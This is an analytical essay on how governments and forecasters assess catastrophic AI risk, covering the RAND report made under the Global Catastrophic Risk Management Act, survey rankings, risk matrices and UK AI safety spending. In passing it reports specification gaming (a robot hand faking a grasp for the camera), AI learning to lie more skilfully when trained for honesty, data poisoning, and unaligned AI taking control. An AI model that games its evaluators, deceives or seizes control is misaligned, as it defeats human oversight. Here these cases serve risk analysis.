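The United States Congress told the Federal Emergency Management Agency to help assess the risks of emerging technologies, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It describes the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain and does not rank the six risks.

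### What Congress ordered

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Its definition of global catastrophic risk sets no minimum number of deaths, whereas the 2022 forecasting tournament counted a catastrophe only if at least a tenth of humanity died. Its definition of existential risk is narrower than Toby Ord's, which also covers disasters from which the survivors could never recover.

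Congress included "emerging technologies" among its examples of threats, whether the harm is intentional or accidental, but did not name AI. RAND's researchers treated AI as a separate risk and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) have to coordinate the assessment with officials from across the government, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and NASA. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have had the president set up an interagency committee on the subject instead. Under the Act, the first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years. According to the U.S. Code, each report must include:

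- experts' estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences
- estimates for each of the most worrying threats, where these are "reasonably feasible and credible"
- a full list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why

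The Act also requires the department and FEMA to add a strategy to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which coordinate the work of federal agencies in emergencies. The strategy must explain how the government would provide civilians with food, water, shelter, basic communications, health services and public safety after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are barely working, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. The U.S. Code gives FEMA a year after the strategy is added to test it in an exercise, and the department another year to report to Congress.

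Such a strategy can work even if the cause of the catastrophe isn't known in detail, so it would also apply after an AI disaster. British plans similarly cover consequences that many risks share.

### Four kinds of consequence

RAND wrote the report at a research centre it runs for the Department of Homeland Security. Willis and colleagues searched databases for unclassified research on the six dangers and summarised it. Their conclusions do not necessarily reflect the department's views.

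The assessment divided consequences into four categories. Mortality is the rough number of deaths within a few years, in bands from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". Ecosystem instability is damage to the natural systems that people depend on. Societal instability is disruption of the economy and government. Reduced human capability, a category that draws on the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is the loss of things such as bodily health or control over one's surroundings. For the last three, the researchers considered how intense, widespread and lasting the harm would be.

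Willis and colleagues added the other categories because a danger could kill relatively few people and still bring society to a halt. They also included slow disasters, giving the example of AI's gradual integration into critical infrastructure, which might end in the collapse of civilisation. A paper for the UN's disaster office had set a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Willis and colleagues used that threshold alongside their own measures because it seemed to leave out gradual harm and losses other than deaths and money.

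This framework suits AI better than the British one because it covers both sudden and gradual harm. But its AI entry ranges from political instability to the end of human decision-making, which makes it almost as hard to compare with an asteroid as the Forum's AI entry is with a flood.

### Why RAND did not rank the dangers by probability

Congress had asked for likelihoods, but the researchers did not make these their main result, and they explained why in part of a chapter. They argued that there is too little evidence about new or poorly understood dangers to support a probability, and they expected that even structured expert elicitation would not be enough. They also thought the six dangers arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

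For each danger, the assessment covers what could cause it, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. This shows which steps towards a catastrophe researchers understand and where people could intervene.

Willis and colleagues also wanted a framework that people on both sides of an ethical disagreement could accept. Multiplying probability by harm gives enormous weight to extinction if one counts the trillions of people who might otherwise live. Critics object that this could lead to sacrificing people alive today, and some argue that talk of an AI catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes.

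| Danger | Likelihood | Next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Growing, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Steady or falling | Craters and observations of near-Earth objects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
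| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Rising | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones or laboratory accidents |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Steady | Clear but incomplete geological record |

These figures are enough for the 30-year estimates for some dangers. Over 30 years, the chance of an eruption of the largest kind is about 0.2%, and the average chance of an impact by an asteroid about 3 km across is about 0.0003%. But a total for all six dangers would depend almost entirely on nuclear war, pandemics and AI, for which the estimates are either missing or too widely spread to be useful. The tasks that Willis and colleagues list from the Act do not include a 30-year total. In their summary, they say only that the overall risk has been increasing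 and will probably continue to increase.

The assessment's description of AI risk as "deeply uncertain" is understandable, since expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ more than tenfold. But the phrase gives officials little guidance, because it could describe a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. A probability range with an explanation, like the one Pamlin and Armstrong published in 2015, would at least have shown how much informed people disagree.

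The report's vocabulary may also confuse readers. Statisticians usually call uncertainty "epistemic" if more knowledge could reduce it and "aleatory" if it comes from chance. Willis and colleagues almost reverse these terms, using "epistemic" for things nobody can know, such as the true probability of a nuclear war. They define confidence more clearly. Low confidence in an estimate means that it could easily change, not that the event is unlikely.

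### How AI could lead to a catastrophe

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, and compare it to petrol poured on a fire. Unlike an asteroid or an eruption, AI has no physical force with which to destroy things directly. They think it mostly worsens dangers of human origin, in which algorithms can influence or take over people's decisions.

The assessment divides the dangers that AI could amplify into two groups. The first consists of acute risks: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, although British officials would class climate change as chronic. The second consists of slower risks, including the disruption of society, government, the economy and critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over decisions.

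Someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately, or AI that influences important systems could act against human goals without anyone intending harm. In the first case, AI might help to design a chemical weapon or a molecule with pandemic potential. The researchers add that such help matters only if the information is hard to get elsewhere and its absence is the main thing stopping the attacker. For example, the design for a pathogen would be of little use to someone without a laboratory.

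In the second case, the trouble can start with a badly specified goal, as Russell and Armstrong feared. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball and had a person judge whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Willis and colleagues see a similar problem in training AI to be honest. Trainers can punish only the lies they detect, so the system may learn to lie more skilfully.

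Systems can also fail in conditions that differ from their training. One study found that facial analysis software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, after training on data dominated by lighter-skinned people. Attackers can cause failures, for example by corrupting as little as 0.1% of the training data, or by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car does not recognise it.

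These examples show that AI systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee. It is much less certain that failures like misreading a stop sign could lead to a global catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The researchers acknowledge this gap, rating the evidence on both the likelihood and the consequences of AI risk as poor.

The assessment also projects that the risk from AI will grow over the next decade as AI becomes more capable and people use it more widely, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

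The report's chart of dangers has separate entries for "AI's effects on existing risks" and "Unaligned artificial general intelligence". An unaligned system could push people out of power even if the risk of war and disease were low, so it is a danger in its own right. In their summary, Willis and colleagues nevertheless describe AI risk as "primarily" an amplification of existing risks. Officials who read only the summary might conclude that good policies on nuclear weapons and pandemics would deal with most of the problem.

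The chapter calls existing systems "narrow AI" that works in a single field of thought, although it also describes language models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The "narrow" label was already doubtful in 2024 and is now plainly wrong.

### Asteroids as a comparison

For asteroids, the researchers could quantify nearly every step from cause to harm. An object about 30 m across, big enough to devastate a city, hits the Earth roughly once a century, and one of about 300 m, which could devastate a country, hits every 100,000 years or so. Astronomers' estimates of these intervals are uncertain by a factor of about two, much less than the disagreement over AI.

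Models can then estimate casualties from an asteroid's size. If an asteroid 60 to 80 m across struck near a medium-sized American city, it would release about as much energy as an 11-megaton nuclear bomb and probably kill tens of thousands of people. An asteroid about 700 m across striking north-west Africa would kill or injure millions. Researchers can check such models against real events. In 2013, an object about 18 m across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and its blast wave injured more than 1,000 people.

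Astronomers have found most of the asteroids more than 1 km across that could hit the Earth, and none of them will do so for at least a century. The chance of such an impact in the next 30 years is therefore well below the long-run average, and the remaining risk comes mainly from comets and undiscovered asteroids. NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid.

Researchers cannot reduce uncertainty about AI the way they can for an asteroid's orbit, because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on decisions that people have not yet made. They can test today's systems, but new products may change the risk.

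Willis and colleagues recommend that governments develop plans and strategies for risks whose assessments have adequate evidence, and do research to reduce uncertainty about the others. Followed strictly, this advice would have governments plan for asteroids but only research AI, even if AI were the greater danger. Willis and colleagues partly avoid this result by also recommending that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

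The assessment, written for the Department of Homeland Security, lists a broader set of measures against AI risk than one might expect, including pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-stakes decisions, and retaining the ability to undo changes to a system that causes harm. Under response and recovery, however, it describes planning as "not applicable" to AI because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. Its response and recovery measures for nuclear war include stockpiles of food and medicine, which would probably also help after a collapse that involved AI.

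### What followed the report

RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the report on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the first report to Congress. Two weeks later, The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) called it the Department of Homeland Security's first such assessment. The department commissioned the report to meet the Act's requirements, but the disclaimer means its judgements on AI are RAND's and not official American policy.

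The next stage was the strategy for looking after civilians. The Act sets no deadline for the strategy, and the deadlines for the exercise and the final report to Congress depend on when the department and FEMA finish it. They could therefore delay all three indefinitely without missing a deadline. It is unclear whether they have completed any part of this work, or whether a finished strategy would mention AI.

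President Donald Trump ordered a separate assessment, the National Risk Register, in an executive order of 18 March 2025 called "Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness". The national security adviser had until mid-November 2025 to coordinate the register, which would identify and quantify "natural and malign risks" to the country's infrastructure and its users. Trump wanted the figures to guide federal budget priorities and private investment, among other things. It is unclear whether officials have finished or published the register.

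The order's instruction to quantify risks goes further than RAND was willing to go, and a register of threats to infrastructure would probably be more like Britain's register than like the 2024 report. The order does not tell officials to include AI. An attack on the power grid that used AI would clearly count as malign, but an AI system that damaged the grid by accident would be neither natural nor malign. Read literally, the president's wording therefore leaves out one of the two ways RAND thought AI could cause a catastrophe.

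The Act does not require another full assessment of global catastrophic risks until December 2033. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose risk RAND does not expect to change, but it could leave Congress without an update on AI, the risk RAND's researchers found hardest to judge, for almost a decade.

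## Why the same risk gets different ranks

A rank depends on what else is on the list, so 30th of 33 and 17th of 28 are hard to compare. It is easier to take a few dangers that several lists share and see how AI does against those. Three surveys include misinformation, cyber attacks, war and AI, under slightly different names:

| Survey | What respondents judged | Time horizon | AI's rank | Order of the four shared dangers |
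|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | Severity | Two years | 30th of 33 | Misinformation, war, cyber attacks, AI |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | Severity | Ten years | 5th of 33 | Misinformation, AI, cyber attacks, war |
| United Nations, 2024 | Likelihood and severity | Until 2050 | 17th of 28 | Misinformation, war, cyber attacks, AI |
| Policy Horizons Canada, 2024 | Likelihood and impact | One year to ten or more | 6th of 35 | Misinformation, cyber attacks, AI, war |

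Misinformation leads in every row, while AI ranges from second place to last. The World Economic Forum's two rows use the same respondents and questionnaire, so the longer time horizon alone moved AI from last to second. The other two surveys differ from the Forum's in several ways at once, including definitions, scales and respondents.

### What counts as harm from AI

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much the definition of a risk matters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. For a global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Someone scoring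 the Forum's entry, which covers any harm from AI, could have either event in mind.

The smaller event would score 4 out of 5 on the British likelihood scale, the same as a pandemic. Experts and superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying that by their estimates of whether it will happen gives about 16% over roughly five years for the experts and about 18% for the superforecasters, who put the event at 70% by 2050. Both figures fall in the 5% to 25% band, which scores a 4. The chance for Britain alone would be lower, because the event could happen anywhere in the world. The experts' estimate of a global catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% under slow progress, which scores a 1.

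Seth Baum, who led the literature review for the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report, argues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020) that researchers must account for severity whenever they quantify the probability of a catastrophe, because the two are linked. People often overlook this when they compare estimates. In a discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one reader asked why 13 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety had put AI risk by 2100 at 25% when superforecasters in the XPT, a forecasting tournament, had put it at 2.13%. Samotsvety had estimated the chance that AI with the wrong goals takes control, while the superforecasters had estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. A takeover need not kill that many people, so the two numbers don't show how far the groups disagree.

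Even the wording of a question can change the answers. *Extinction of the human species* cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome.

### Converting a century into five years

British officials look two or five years ahead, while the tournament's best-known figures run to 2100. To convert one into the other, we have to assume how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is that the chance of disaster is the same every year, as it roughly is for asteroid impacts.

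Hadshar gives the tournament's final median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. Forecasting closed in late 2022, about 78 years before the end of 2100. If the yearly chance is a constant p, the chance of no catastrophe in 78 years is (1 − p)^78. For the experts this is 88%, so p is 1 − 0.88^(1/78), or about 0.164%. The chance over five years is 1 − (1 − p)^5.

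| Group | By 2100 | Each year | Over five years | Over two years | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 0.164% | 0.82% | 0.33% | 2 (0.2–1%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.028% | 0.14% | 0.06% | 1 (under 0.2%) |

Officials would use a two-year period if they classed the catastrophe as malicious and a five-year period if they did not, but the choice changes neither score. The two groups' estimates differ nearly sixfold, but their scores differ by only one step.

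A constant yearly chance is a poor assumption for AI. The chance of a flood stays much the same from year to year because the river changes little, but the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on systems that are changing quickly. The superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. A constant chance would have implied a risk by 2030 of 1.3% for the experts and 0.22% for the superforecasters, but their actual forecasts were 0.35% and 0.01%.

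Their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a yearly chance that rises and then falls somewhat:

| Period | AI experts, each year | Superforecasters, each year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.24% | 0.04% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The later fall makes sense if the most dangerous time is when powerful AI is new. At these rates, the experts' five-year figure would be about 0.2% in the 2020s, on the border between scores 1 and 2, and about 1.2% in the 2030s, which scores 3. A register with a five-year horizon would show the increase only when it was less than five years away.

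The institute asked about 2030 directly in its 2026 survey, so the conversion is unnecessary for the next few years. The experts' estimate of 0.08% under slow progress scores 1. Their estimate of 1% under rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, is on the border between 2 and 3. The assumed speed of AI progress therefore affects the score at least as much as the choice between experts and superforecasters did in 2022.

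### Events, drivers and shared effects

When assessors treat AI as a driver, its harm goes into other entries, where it can be too small to change a score. Cybercrime is an example. The experts in the 2026 survey expected Americans to report losses of $46 billion to the FBI in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The difference of $24 billion a year is a fair measure of what faster AI would add to one risk. But both totals are in the tens of billions, so both would get the top score for economic cost on the British scale, and AI's share would vanish. (Officials score single attacks, not a year's crime, but the same thing could happen with the cost of an attack.)

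AI can also rank higher if assessors attribute to it disasters that also fit other entries on the list. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause and from AI. Under rapid AI progress, their medians for 2100 were 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

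Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the first group would probably count the deaths under AI and the second under pandemics. The Forum's respondents face the same choice, and AI ranks lower when more of them count such harms elsewhere.

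### Scales with a ceiling

In the 2026 British register, a pandemic, a national power outage and a loss of drinking water all have the top impact score of 5, according to the UK Government's guide. In 2023, a large attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was "equally catastrophic", according to the cyber security news site The Record. The top band starts just above 1,000 deaths, so an AI system that killed everyone in the country would get the same score.

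Likelihood alone determines the order of risks that share the top impact score. Suppose an accident has a 15% chance of killing 1,100 people in Britain within five years. It scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and the expected number of deaths is 165. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which at a constant yearly rate is about 0.024% over five years. Extinction scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, so it ranks far below the accident, even though the expected number of deaths in a country of 70 million is about 17,000, about 100 times as many.

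Even without the ceiling, the order would depend on which of the superforecasters' forecasts one uses. They put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. Spread evenly over the eight years, that gives an expected toll of about 44 deaths in Britain over five years, which puts the accident first again.

### Averages, medians and the people who answer

The Forum's average of 3.50 for AI over two years does not show how many respondents expect a disaster. About 24% of respondents gave AI a 5 or higher. If all of them gave it a 5, the others averaged about 3.0. If instead 10% expected the worst and gave it the maximum of 7, and 14% gave it a 5, the others averaged about 2.8. The published figures would be the same in both cases.

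Averaging also treats every step on the scale as the same size. Suppose 100 people rate two risks. All of them give X a 4, while 90 give Y a 3 and ten give it a 7. X has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.4. But people who think about disasters often have much larger steps in mind, and on the British scale each step means roughly five times as many deaths. If each step meant ten times as much harm, the average harm that respondents expect from Y would be about a hundred times that from X. The Forum describes only the ends of its scale, so nobody knows what size of step its respondents had in mind.

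Extreme answers affect a median even less. In the tournament's first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, and at least one put it at zero. The group's final median was 0.0001%. Among 88 people, that one high answer alone would raise the mean to about 0.25%, or 2,500 times the median. Neither figure is obviously right, because the median disregards a minority that may know something, and one person can determine the mean.

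In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) cite Alexey Turchin's argument that, for safety, planners should use the earliest date when general AI might arrive rather than the median estimate. They also warn that multiplying the median probability that superintelligence arrives by the median probability that it then kills everyone can give a substantially different result from the median overall probability that superintelligence will kill everyone.

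How large a risk appears also depends on who is surveyed. In the 2026 survey, members of the public estimated a 35% chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the experts estimated 62%.

### Criticism of risk matrices

Researchers criticised risk matrices long before anyone proposed using one for AI. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed them mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also argued that the categories alone are not enough to divide money well between countermeasures.

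He called matrices "worse than useless" for hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Suppose likelihood and harm each run from 0 to 1, a grid splits each scale at 0.5, and every hazard's likelihood and harm add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35 falls in the lowest cell, and its expected harm is 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.1 and a harm of 0.65 falls in a middle cell, but its expected harm is only 0.065. The same reversal happens whenever one hazard is in the lowest cell and the other is in a middle cell, so anyone who follows the grid picks the wrong hazard each time and would do better choosing at random.

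Many real dangers resemble these, since small floods are common and huge ones rare. The grid overrates the severe hazard in the example, but a grid with a ceiling on impact can underrate a severe hazard, as in the comparison between the accident and extinction. The direction of the error depends on where officials draw the boundaries.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a case from Cox in which the method of an American military standard, 882C, ranks two environmental hazards involving fuel leaks in the wrong order. Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements inside them, rather than abandoning them. Britain partly does this by publishing its bands and marking the uncertainty around each point, but the bands themselves still cause ranking errors.

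### Criticism of national risk assessments

In *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk*, New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson (2023) tested how far a national ranking depends on its assumptions. They ranked six invented risks by expected deaths while varying the scenario (challenging or worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate for future harm (zero or 3% a year) and the decision rule. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses. Discounting is especially important for AI. At 3% a year, a death 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today, so discounting lowers the rank of dangers expected late in the century.

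They also plotted the invented risks on a matrix. Three landed close together near the highest-priority corner, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of another.

Boyd and Wilson examined what five national assessments leave out, and the Zurich study looked at similar questions in nine European countries. Hardly any of these assessments included a global catastrophic or existential risk. Norway's mentions that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees but does not discuss the worldwide consequences. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had a top impact category that roughly matched Covid-19, and even in those two countries a much worse pandemic would have got the same score.

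Boyd and Wilson concluded that several existential risks appear to outweigh everything national assessments usually contain, even if governments count only people alive today and look one year ahead. They want governments to hold a public debate about the scenarios, time horizon and discount rate, then replace the matrix with a ranking by expected harm. The debate is a good idea whatever the format. The ranking is more doubtful for AI, because the tournament's two groups gave probabilities of extinction by 2030 that differ two-hundredfold, and expected deaths would differ by the same factor. Boyd and Wilson accept that such probabilities are highly uncertain, but point out that governments already score other hazards with uncertain probabilities.

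In 2015, for example, Swiss analysts put the chance of a very strong solar storm at 1 in 80 a year, and in 2020 at 1 in 1,700. This lowered the estimated chance of one within five years from about 6% to 0.3%, or from 4 to 2 on the British likelihood scale. The change came from a new mathematical analysis, which concluded that the likely intensity of a storm declines with the time since the last one. Later research on tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common after all.

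Beard and colleagues found that the evidence for AI was even thinner. Of the 66 sources on existential hazards they reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They rated each method for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and practical value. Surveys that simply combine expert opinions, the usual method for AI, scored medium for rigour and low for treatment of uncertainty and practical value. Adapted scientific models, such as climate or influenza models, scored best, but no comparable model exists for AI.

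No method did well on everything. Beard and colleagues recommended more structured elicitation, in which experts explain their reasons and revise their answers, and said AI was a subject that needed it. They also suggested it for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 table, which they thought lacked a transparent method for its probabilities. The 2022 tournament largely followed this advice for AI, but the two groups still disagreed widely at the end.

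### What registers are for

Officials can answer much of this criticism by saying they never meant to rank dangers to humanity. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government (2025) describes the classified assessment behind the British register as its account of the most serious acute risks. It uses the assessment to prepare operational plans that set out who does what in each catastrophic emergency. Even Boyd and Wilson list such planning among the proper aims of a national assessment, along with helping local authorities build capacity and identifying consequences common to many risks.

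For planning, the ceiling on impact is sensible, because a planner gains little from a scale that distinguishes a million deaths from 70 million. AI's absence from the grid does not indicate whether officials consider it a small danger.

This defence does not answer every complaint. Sam Hilton, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, interviewed twelve civil servants and reported to Parliament that the British assessment did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, or those with a low probability and a high impact. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* treats this as a failure of planning, because nobody has prepared for an emergency that nobody has explored. According to Boyd and Wilson, European Commission guidance recommends that countries include any risk, however rare, whose impact would probably exceed 0.6% of national income, and ideally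 look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. A serious AI catastrophe would meet both criteria.

### Method and real disagreement

One way to tell the effects of method from real disagreement about AI is to look for pairs of results in which only one thing changed:

| Comparison | Who answered | What changed | AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | Same people | Two years or ten | 30th or 5th |
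| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, by 2050 | Same experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion, or a tenth of humanity | 62%, or 1% to 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, by 2030 | Same experts | Slow or rapid AI progress | 0.08% or 1% |
| Tournament of 2022, by 2100 | Superforecasters or AI experts | Only the people | 2.13% or 12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023, by 2100 | Sceptical or concerned participants | Only the people | 0.12% or 20% |

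The first two rows show the effect of method. The same people gave very different answers because they were asked different questions, without contradicting themselves or anyone else. Different questions also explain most of the contrast between AI's 30th place in the Forum's ranking and its first place among causes of extinction.

The third row concerns how fast AI improves, which is a factual question that evidence can settle within a few years. People who expect rapid progress have good reason to rank AI higher than people who do not.

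The last two rows show real disagreement, because everyone had the same definition and deadline. The roughly 170-fold gap in the last row overstates how far informed people usually differ, because for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues deliberately chose participants who disagreed. The definition also widened the gap. When the researchers asked about an event that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. That gap is still about thirtyfold, and no change of scale or averaging rule would remove it.

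The disagreement is much smaller for lesser disasters. In 2026 the superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the experts gave 62%. Both groups most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyber attacks. People disagree more about how likely harm on that scale is to grow into a global catastrophe. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die, while others thought rapid progress would leave too little time to adapt. The forecasters' figures imply about a one-in-six chance that the first of these smaller disasters will happen by 2031, and how governments respond to it would be better evidence on this question than another survey.

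## Whether the rankings changed spending and policy

Governments have spent much more on addressing the dangers of AI since 2023. AI entered the main risk assessments over the same period, but there is little sign that the assessments caused the increase.

The best evidence of influence would be a budget or law that cites a risk's rank or score. Weaker evidence would be spending that rises soon after a risk moves up a list, or officials saying that an assessment guided them. An assessment cannot have caused spending that came before it. Even if the spending came afterwards, one event may have prompted both, and the obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within 14 months, the British government had funded an AI taskforce and mentioned AI in its National Risk Register, and the World Economic Forum had listed AI as a separate risk.

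The Forum's ranking is a poor explanation for any rise in spending, because AI's place has barely changed since 2024. A minister could still have noticed how high AI ranks among risks over the next ten years.

Since 2014, the OECD has recommended that governments use national risk assessments to help set priorities for disaster prevention and emergency services. Some officials say their governments do. The Welsh Government, for example, says its own classified register informs policy and helps to set priorities. In such statements, officials explain what the documents are for but rarely identify spending that would have been different without the assessment.

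### The British taskforce of 2023

Britain is the best country for a test by dates, because it publishes both its register and its main spending on AI safety.

| Date | Risk assessment | Spending or policy on AI |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2023 | | Taskforce announced, then given £100 million |
| August 2023 | Register calls AI a chronic risk | |
| September 2023 | | Taskforce renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce |
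| November 2023 | | AI Safety Summit and AI Safety Institute |
| January 2025 | Updated register lists AI among chronic risks | AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| June 2025 | | £240 million for the institute over four years |
| July 2025 | *Chronic Risks Analysis* | |
| July 2026 | New register, with AI still a chronic risk | |
| October 2026 | | Another £120 million for the institute |

The UK government announced the £100 million for an AI taskforce on 24 April 2023, more than three months before the register came out, and its reasons were mostly unrelated to risk. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would invest in infrastructure for large AI models and in buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers hoped for faster growth and "sovereign" capabilities that did not depend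 on foreign suppliers. They also promised to make AI safe and reliable, partly so that businesses and the public would trust it enough to use it.

The taskforce turned towards safety later in the year. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, and introduced the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November. The government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that it set up the institute because people's ability to develop powerful systems had outpaced their ability to make them safe.

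The renaming came five weeks after the register, so the register could in principle have encouraged it. Tech Monitor reported in August 2023 that, according to the government, the risks of AI were driving its safety agenda, including the planned summit. This is the closest thing to an official link between the register and the policy, but it concerns the risks themselves, not their classification. Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* also notes that the government had already promised the summit.

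Robert Hall, author of a book on resilience, noticed the same odd order in other policies. He wrote in Rowe (2023), *UK risk register digest*, that a risk assessment usually comes before a strategy and shapes it. The register instead appeared five months after the government updated its security and foreign policy and eight months after it published its resilience framework.

The register came out in August 2023, too late to have influenced the £100 million. Ministers could have read the classified assessment behind it long before then, so the dates don't rule out that the assessment influenced the funding. But if a secret assessment of AI's dangers had prompted the taskforce, it would be strange for ministers to ask it to start with public services.

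### The AI Security Institute's budget

The institute's later budgets are also hard to connect to the register. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation. The department said the money would maintain the institute's current operations.

The four-year total of £240 million for the government's main AI safety body comes from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets. It was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan to make the most of the technology, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £2 billion also included up to £500 million for a new unit to support British AI.

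The *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed a month later. It lists the institute among existing measures against AI risk and cites the AI Opportunities Action Plan as an example of how the country is dealing with its growing reliance on digital platforms. Because both already existed, these references don't show that the assessment influenced policy.

That October, three months after the analysis had set out AI's risks in four pages, the department published its plans for the institute, and the total was still £240 million. This is only weak evidence that the analysis had no effect, because the Treasury had already fixed the department's overall budget. But the department said it could move money between programmes, so an increase was possible.

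The institute gets about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that the department plans to spend on research and development over the four years. The Met Office, which forecasts the storms and heatwaves on the register, gets £1.47 billion, about six times as much, partly to pay for a supercomputer. The difference doesn't show how officials rank AI against bad weather, because forecasting has many everyday uses and testing AI models mostly requires staff and computing time.

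### The October 2026 package

The strongest case for the register's influence is more recent. In July 2026 the government added several cyber risks to the register and linked them to the spread of AI. Three months later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced new money for much the same dangers:

| Purpose | New money | Closest entry in the assessments |
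|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Pandemics and biological attacks |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | AI, a chronic risk without a score |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million | Cyber attacks on infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber attacks on infrastructure |
| Research on AI and jobs | £10 million a year | AI, a chronic risk without a score |

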